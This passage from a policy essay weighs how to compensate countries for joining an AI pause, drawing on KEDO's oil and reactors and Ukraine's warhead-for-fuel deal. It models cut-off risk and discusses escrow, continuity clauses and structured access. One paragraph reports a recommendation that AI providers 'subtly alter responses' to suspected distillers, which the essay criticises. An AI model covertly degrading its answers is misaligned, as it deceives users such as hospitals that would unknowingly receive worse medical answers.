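Nuclear suppliers had no close equivalent to hosted access, where the provider can switch off the model. The nearest would be to build the power station in the supplier's own country and export the electricity by cable. Much of the evidence on reactors therefore applies better to donated chips and training than to hosted access.

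### The danger of sharing too little

Refusing to share can also spread dangerous technology. In 1974, the United States stopped signing new contracts to enrich uranium for foreign reactors, which made Brazil doubt that it could rely on American fuel. The next year Brazil reached a deal with West Germany for reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. It had other reasons to want these, including prestige and rivalry with Argentina, but the American refusal made the German offer more attractive.

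Countries can get AI from many suppliers. A ministry that couldn't get hosted access on reasonable terms might download a Chinese model instead, and no foreign provider would see how the ministry used it. The hosted model might be more capable but less risky in practice, because the provider would monitor its use. A country that felt excluded from the benefits might also be more willing to start its own programme, or to shelter companies that wanted to avoid the pause.

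This argument only supports sharing something that the recipient could get elsewhere. If no one else offered private frontier weights, for example, refusing to share them would push the recipient towards a weaker free model. Some governments would also have an incentive to threaten to build an AI programme when they had no intention of doing so, so payers should check whether the threat is realistic.

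Many useful AI applications, such as the text-message maths tutor in Ghana and the offline crop-disease app, don't need a frontier model, so payers can usually help without sharing anything dangerous. A country that wanted AI for schools and farms could receive nearly everything it asked for. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals, which they consider promising and low-risk.

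Cybersecurity is the main exception, because the strongest models help attackers as well as defenders. A payer could give vetted staff at a country's cyber agency access to a restricted model and give the rest of the government an ordinary one. Alternatively, the provider's own experts could test the country's power grid and hospitals and hand over the fixes, which would improve the country's defences without giving it direct access to the model.

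### Safeguards

The main safeguard for hosted models is structured access, which means people can use a model only through a system the provider controls. The provider keeps the weights, limits how far users can alter the model's behaviour, and can tighten the rules when a new danger appears. Dennis and colleagues suggest that developers could start by offering frontier systems this way instead of releasing them openly.

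Small changes to the contract would reduce resale and distillation. The payer could issue credits to named hospitals and schools instead of giving one large balance to a ministry. If the credits expired each year and the allowance increased only as real use grew, recipients would have few unused credits to sell. Anthropic already asks some users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale, and hides the detailed reasoning that is most useful for training another model. But verification could exclude people without formal identity documents, so a school might have to vouch for its pupils.

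The US agencies recommend that AI companies share information about suspicious activity, because someone who spreads requests across several providers may look harmless to each of them. They also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. This would be a bad idea in a compensation scheme, because a hospital that sent an unusually large number of requests during an epidemic could also be suspected and receive worse medical answers without knowing it. The provider should instead suspend suspicious accounts openly and give essential services a quick way to appeal.

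## Whether either side could break the deal after payment

A provider that can suspend a suspicious account can also suspend an honest one. Recipients would therefore prefer compensation that nobody can take back, such as money already in the bank. Payers would prefer something they can stop if the recipient starts a forbidden training run, which is why O'Keefe wants benefits to be robust to defection. The forms run from the easiest to stop to the hardest:

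| Form | If the payer stops | If the recipient leaves the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The recipient loses the service at once, along with anything that depends on it | The payer ends access and saves the cost of supplying it |
| Annual cash | The recipient keeps past payments and loses later ones | The payer saves the later payments |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | The chips work for a few more years without repairs or replacements | The payer can refuse replacements but can't easily remove the chips |
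| Lump sum | The recipient already has the money | The payer has lost all of it |
| Model weights | The recipient can keep running the model if it has chips | The payer can do nothing, because nobody can recall a copy |

If the recipient keeps a lump sum abroad, foreign governments could freeze it after payment. In 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves.

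### How much the risk of a cut-off costs

Suppose a recipient gets a benefit worth b at the end of each year. Each year there is a chance q that the payer stops for good before delivering it, and the recipient discounts future benefits at a yearly rate r. The chance that the benefit lasts for t years is (1 − q)^t, so the benefit in year t is worth b × [(1 − q)/(1 + r)]^t today. The total over all future years is:

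Value = b(1 − q)/(r + q)

If b is $500 million and r is 5 percent, the benefit is worth $10 billion when a cut-off is impossible. With a 10 percent yearly chance of a cut-off, it is worth only $3 billion. The risk matters much less in a short pause:

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Value with no end date | Value over a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2% | $7.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
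| 5% | $4.8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 10% | $3.0 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 20% | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion |

A payer that insists on being free to stop at any time also weakens its own influence, because the recipient will value the benefit less. A government that could gain $4 billion by leaving the pause would stay for a benefit it valued at $10 billion, but not for one it valued at $3 billion. With a lump sum, the risk falls on the payer instead. A recipient that took $10 billion up front and left after three years would keep all of it, although three years of payments at $500 million a year would have been worth only about $1.4 billion.

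Annual cash carries the same risk of a cut-off as hosted access, as the recent cuts in US aid show. But when model access ends, the systems that people have built around it fail too. A hospital might have to find another model, test it and retrain its staff. If a cut-off causes one-off damage of F, the value of access is:

Value = [b(1 − q) − qF]/(r + q)

With damage of $2 billion and a 10 percent yearly risk, access is worth about $1.7 billion instead of $3 billion. If the damage were more than $4.5 billion, the country would do better to refuse access, or at least not to build important services around it.

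### Services that governments and companies withdrew

In 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Khan then reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. According to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. The company later corrected this statement, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose Microsoft's service entirely.

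The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 affected far more people. Anthropic received the order in a letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday (Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan (2026), *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

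US officials acted because they feared that attackers could get around the models' safeguards, not because of anything the foreign users had done. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that when the government began to relent, it first let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. A country receiving hosted access as compensation could have kept every promise and still had to wait behind American customers.

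Still, the interruption lasted less than three weeks. For a service worth $500 million a year, the lost use would be worth about $26 million, so most of the harm would depend on what else stopped working. One temporary suspension is also weak evidence about the yearly chance of a permanent one, which nobody has estimated well.

Governments do take the risk seriously. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) describes access to AI as "fragile and reversible". The paper was written for the T7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7 governments. It recommends that the G7 provide binding access rights, continuity clauses, shared infrastructure and a wider choice of suppliers, but doesn't explain who would enforce the rights.

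Some governments have also committed money. Hyland-Wood and Perrin note that France announced another €655 million for its national AI capabilities soon after the June suspension, and explicitly referred to the suspension when it did. Businesses seem less worried. A survey cited by Fortune (2026) found that 43 percent of UK organisations still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when deciding where to run AI.

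### North Korea's oil and reactors

In the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea agreed to freeze, and eventually dismantle, the reactors and reprocessing plant that could supply plutonium for bombs. In return it would get two modern power reactors, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up an organisation called KEDO to deliver the reactors and the oil.

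The oil arrived, though often late. Jones (1999), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, told Congress that North Korea had received 1.9 million tons by July 1999, at a cost of about $222 million. Shipments were irregular for the first three years because KEDO sometimes ran out of money, and North Korea responded by storing oil. Manyin and Nikitin (2011), in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, report that from 1998 Congress also required the president to certify progress in talks with North Korea before giving KEDO each year's money.

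The reactors were much further behind. They were due by 2003, but full-scale construction began only in September 2001. *The Unfinished Project* (Chang 2006), written while Chang chaired KEDO's board, puts the spending at $1.5 billion and the reactor project at 35 percent complete.

In October 2002, the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil that December. By the end of the month North Korea had expelled international inspectors, and in January it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea blamed its return to weapons work on the unfinished reactors (PBS, 2003) and claimed the equipment at the site as compensation. KEDO cancelled the reactors in May 2006, blaming North Korea's failure to do what their agreement required. North Korea tested a nuclear device that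 October.

The form of payment contributed to the failure. KEDO could easily stop the oil, but doing so didn't restore the freeze and left North Korea with less to lose by ending it. The most valuable part of the deal was a reactor, which was still unfinished after eight years and had produced no electricity. Yearly cash payments would have reached North Korea sooner. But cash wouldn't have removed the suspicion on both sides, and the Bush administration had doubted the deal even before it learned of the uranium programme. Congress would probably have been even less willing to send North Korea money than oil.

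In 2005, South Korea offered to send North Korea two million kilowatts of electricity by power line if it dismantled its nuclear programme. That was as much as the two reactors would have produced, but South Korea could have switched it off. The offer helped restart talks, but North Korea still insisted on getting reactors before it disarmed, while the United States wanted disarmament first. North Korea's demand makes sense if it expected the other side to break its word, though it may also have wanted reactors for prestige or for their plutonium.

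### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads. Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed in the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) that Ukraine would send them all to Russia. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, to make up for the uranium in the warheads.

In a limited first step, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads, both within ten months. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to help with the costs and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling its nuclear forces.

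American officials had suggested cancelling some of Ukraine's energy debt to Russia instead, but Russia preferred to pay in fuel. It did privately agree to cancel some debt in return for the smaller battlefield weapons Ukraine had already given up. The United States, Russia and Britain also gave Ukraine security assurances, including promises to respect its borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it.

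Ukraine's last warheads reached Russia on 1 June 1996. Steven Pifer, a former US diplomat who worked on the deal, wrote for Brookings (2014) that the parties carried it out fairly smoothly. Critics in Ukraine thought their president had sold the weapons too cheaply. Deseret News reported an official estimate of about $1 billion for Ukraine's share of the uranium and quoted an opposition leader who said the president had "shamefully surrendered".

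The security assurances were weaker than Ukraine wanted. They were largely what any country gets on joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Moscow Times. According to Pifer's longer history, *The Trilateral Process* (Brookings, 2016), US officials avoided the word "guarantees" and kept the document from being legally binding, partly so that the Senate wouldn't have to approve it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. It denied breaking its promise, arguing in 2014 that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state to which it owed nothing. The United States and Britain had never promised to fight for Ukraine, but they sent weapons.

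Fuel suited this exchange well because each side could hand over a batch, see what it got back, and stop if the other side stopped. But Russia and Ukraine had already agreed on nearly the same swap in September 1993, and that deal quickly collapsed. The United States then joined the talks and added money and its own assurances. Keeping the warheads was also a weak alternative for Ukraine, since they had a short life and it couldn't refurbish them. Both factors probably mattered more than whether Russia paid in fuel or cash.

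Ukraine exchanged its warheads for reactor fuel while each side still had something to withhold, but the security assurances it received had to last for decades after it had given up its weapons. In an AI pause, a country with chips and researchers could respond to a broken promise by training frontier models again, much as North Korea restarted its reactor. A low-income country with no AI programme couldn't make that threat, so it has more reason to ask for payment early.

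### Putting the money in escrow

In escrow, the payer deposits money with a neutral third party, which releases it once the recipient has met agreed conditions. For a five-year pause, the payer could deposit about $2.2 billion at the start, and the escrow agent would pay out $500 million a year from the deposit and the interest it earns. A new government in the paying country couldn't cancel the payments, and a recipient that broke the pause would lose the money still in escrow.

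In a longer pause, the payer could keep five years of payments in the account and top it up each year. If the payer stopped topping it up, the recipient would still have five years of payments and time to adjust. If the chance of a cut-off were 10 percent a year, this reserve would raise the value of the open-ended benefit from $3 billion to about $4.5 billion.

Japan provided KEDO with $19 million as collateral, which helped it borrow to buy oil when it was short of money. At the average price KEDO had paid, $19 million would buy only about four months' supply, so the collateral could cover a late contribution but not a government's decision to stop contributing.

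The parties would also need someone to decide whether the recipient had broken the deal, which is difficult when each side says the other broke it first. The contract should name a panel that neither side controls and specify what happens to the money if the panel can't agree.

An escrow account could be vulnerable to government action against the bank that holds it. In February 2026, the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer. The next day, MBaer dropped its appeal to keep its Swiss licence and went into liquidation, Chavez reports. An escrow fund would be safer if it spread its money across several countries and currencies.

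The main drawback is political, because a legislature would have to approve several years of payments at once and give up the yearly control that Congress had over KEDO. Rich recipients could make approval easier by also depositing money, which they would lose if they broke the pause. A Gulf state could put up a few billion dollars, but a low-income country couldn't afford to.

### Keeping hosted access running

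A continuity clause is a promise to keep a service running, or to end it only for certain reasons and after notice. Chavez proposes that the US government accept such limits in agreements with trusted partners. The government could cut a partner off only for specific reasons, such as stealing model weights or passing technology to banned users. It would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and essential services such as health care would continue even in an emergency. A compensation deal could use the same terms and also allow a cutoff if the recipient trained AI above the pause's limits.

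The June suspension showed that the government has to make this promise itself, and a later government could still break it. The US promise of continued chip supplies to the United Arab Emirates isn't a law, though US officials have called it "ironclad".

The payer can make a stronger commitment by giving up the means of breaking its promise. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it decided to build future satellites without the ability to do so. The AI equivalent would be handing over the model weights, after which the payer could not cut off access.

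As a possible compromise, an AI developer could leave an older model with a neutral operator, which would run it for recipients during a cut-off but never give them a copy. This makes sense only for models that wouldn't be very dangerous if stolen. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for its code, keeping a copy in Switzerland that European partners could use if the company were forced to stop serving them.

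Recipients could also use several suppliers. If two suppliers each had an independent 10 percent chance of stopping in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be 1 percent. Two American companies wouldn't be independent, because the same government could stop both. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners around the time of the Anthropic order.

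In a pause led by the United States and China, a recipient could use models from both countries. Neither country alone could then cut off all of the recipient's access, but the two could do so together if the recipient broke the pause. North Korea benefited from having several suppliers in its later oil deal. From 2007, five countries were each supposed to provide the equivalent of 200,000 tons of fuel oil. Japan withheld its whole share because of a separate dispute over Japanese citizens North Korea had abducted. The United States, China and Russia delivered their full shares and South Korea delivered most of its share, so North Korea had received about three-quarters of the total when the talks collapsed in 2009.

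A free model can serve as a backup if hosted access is cut off. *You cannot download a data centre* (Sadki, 2026) points out that developing countries that can't achieve hardware sovereignty may still be able to achieve model sovereignty. Suppose a backup costs $50 million a year and reduces the damage from a cut-off from $2 billion to $200 million. If the yearly risk of a cut-off is 10 percent, the backup would raise the value of hosted access from about $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion, even after subtracting its cost. Payers could include that cost in the package.

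### Sharing control of the computers

An international body could own the computers and run models for all the recipients, and stop serving a country only after a vote. KEDO's history suggests that this would be more likely to delay a cut-off than prevent it. After the United States lost faith in the reactors, South Korea resisted cancelling them, so the board suspended construction for a year at a time. The project did not formally end until 2006, but North Korea never got a reactor. The AI body would have a similar weakness if it relied on American chips, software or models, since the US government could stop the supply.

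The computers could also be in the recipient's territory, with staff from both sides monitoring them. In 2004, Jean-Pierre Leng, the European Union's representative on KEDO's board, suggested a similar arrangement for North Korea, in which KEDO would run the reactors under international supervision for 30 or 50 years and North Korea would get the electricity. The idea depended on North Korea changing its attitude to nuclear weapons, and nobody tried it.

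A joint data centre would give both sides something to lose. The recipient could seize the building, and the provider could withdraw its engineers and stop sending replacement chips. But if the model were encrypted and only the provider had the key, seizing the building wouldn't restore the service. A site that ran a freely downloadable model would protect the recipient better, though the provider would still risk losing the chips.

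### Paying cash if access ends

The contract could also require the payer to replace lost access with cash. A payment of $2 billion would cover the damage in the earlier example and raise the value of access from about $1.7 billion back to $3 billion. This requirement would also discourage the payer from cutting off access without a good reason. If it lowered the yearly chance of a cut-off from 10 to 5 percent, access would be worth about $4.8 billion.

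Compensation for lost access should be put in escrow in advance, because a government that breaks its promise of access may also refuse to pay. Recipients that lose access because they broke the pause should get nothing, or they could profit from cheating. But recipients should be paid if a security order like the one in June 2026 cuts off their access, even if the payer has a good reason for the order. The payer could then withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous without breaking the deal, and the recipient would have money to replace it.
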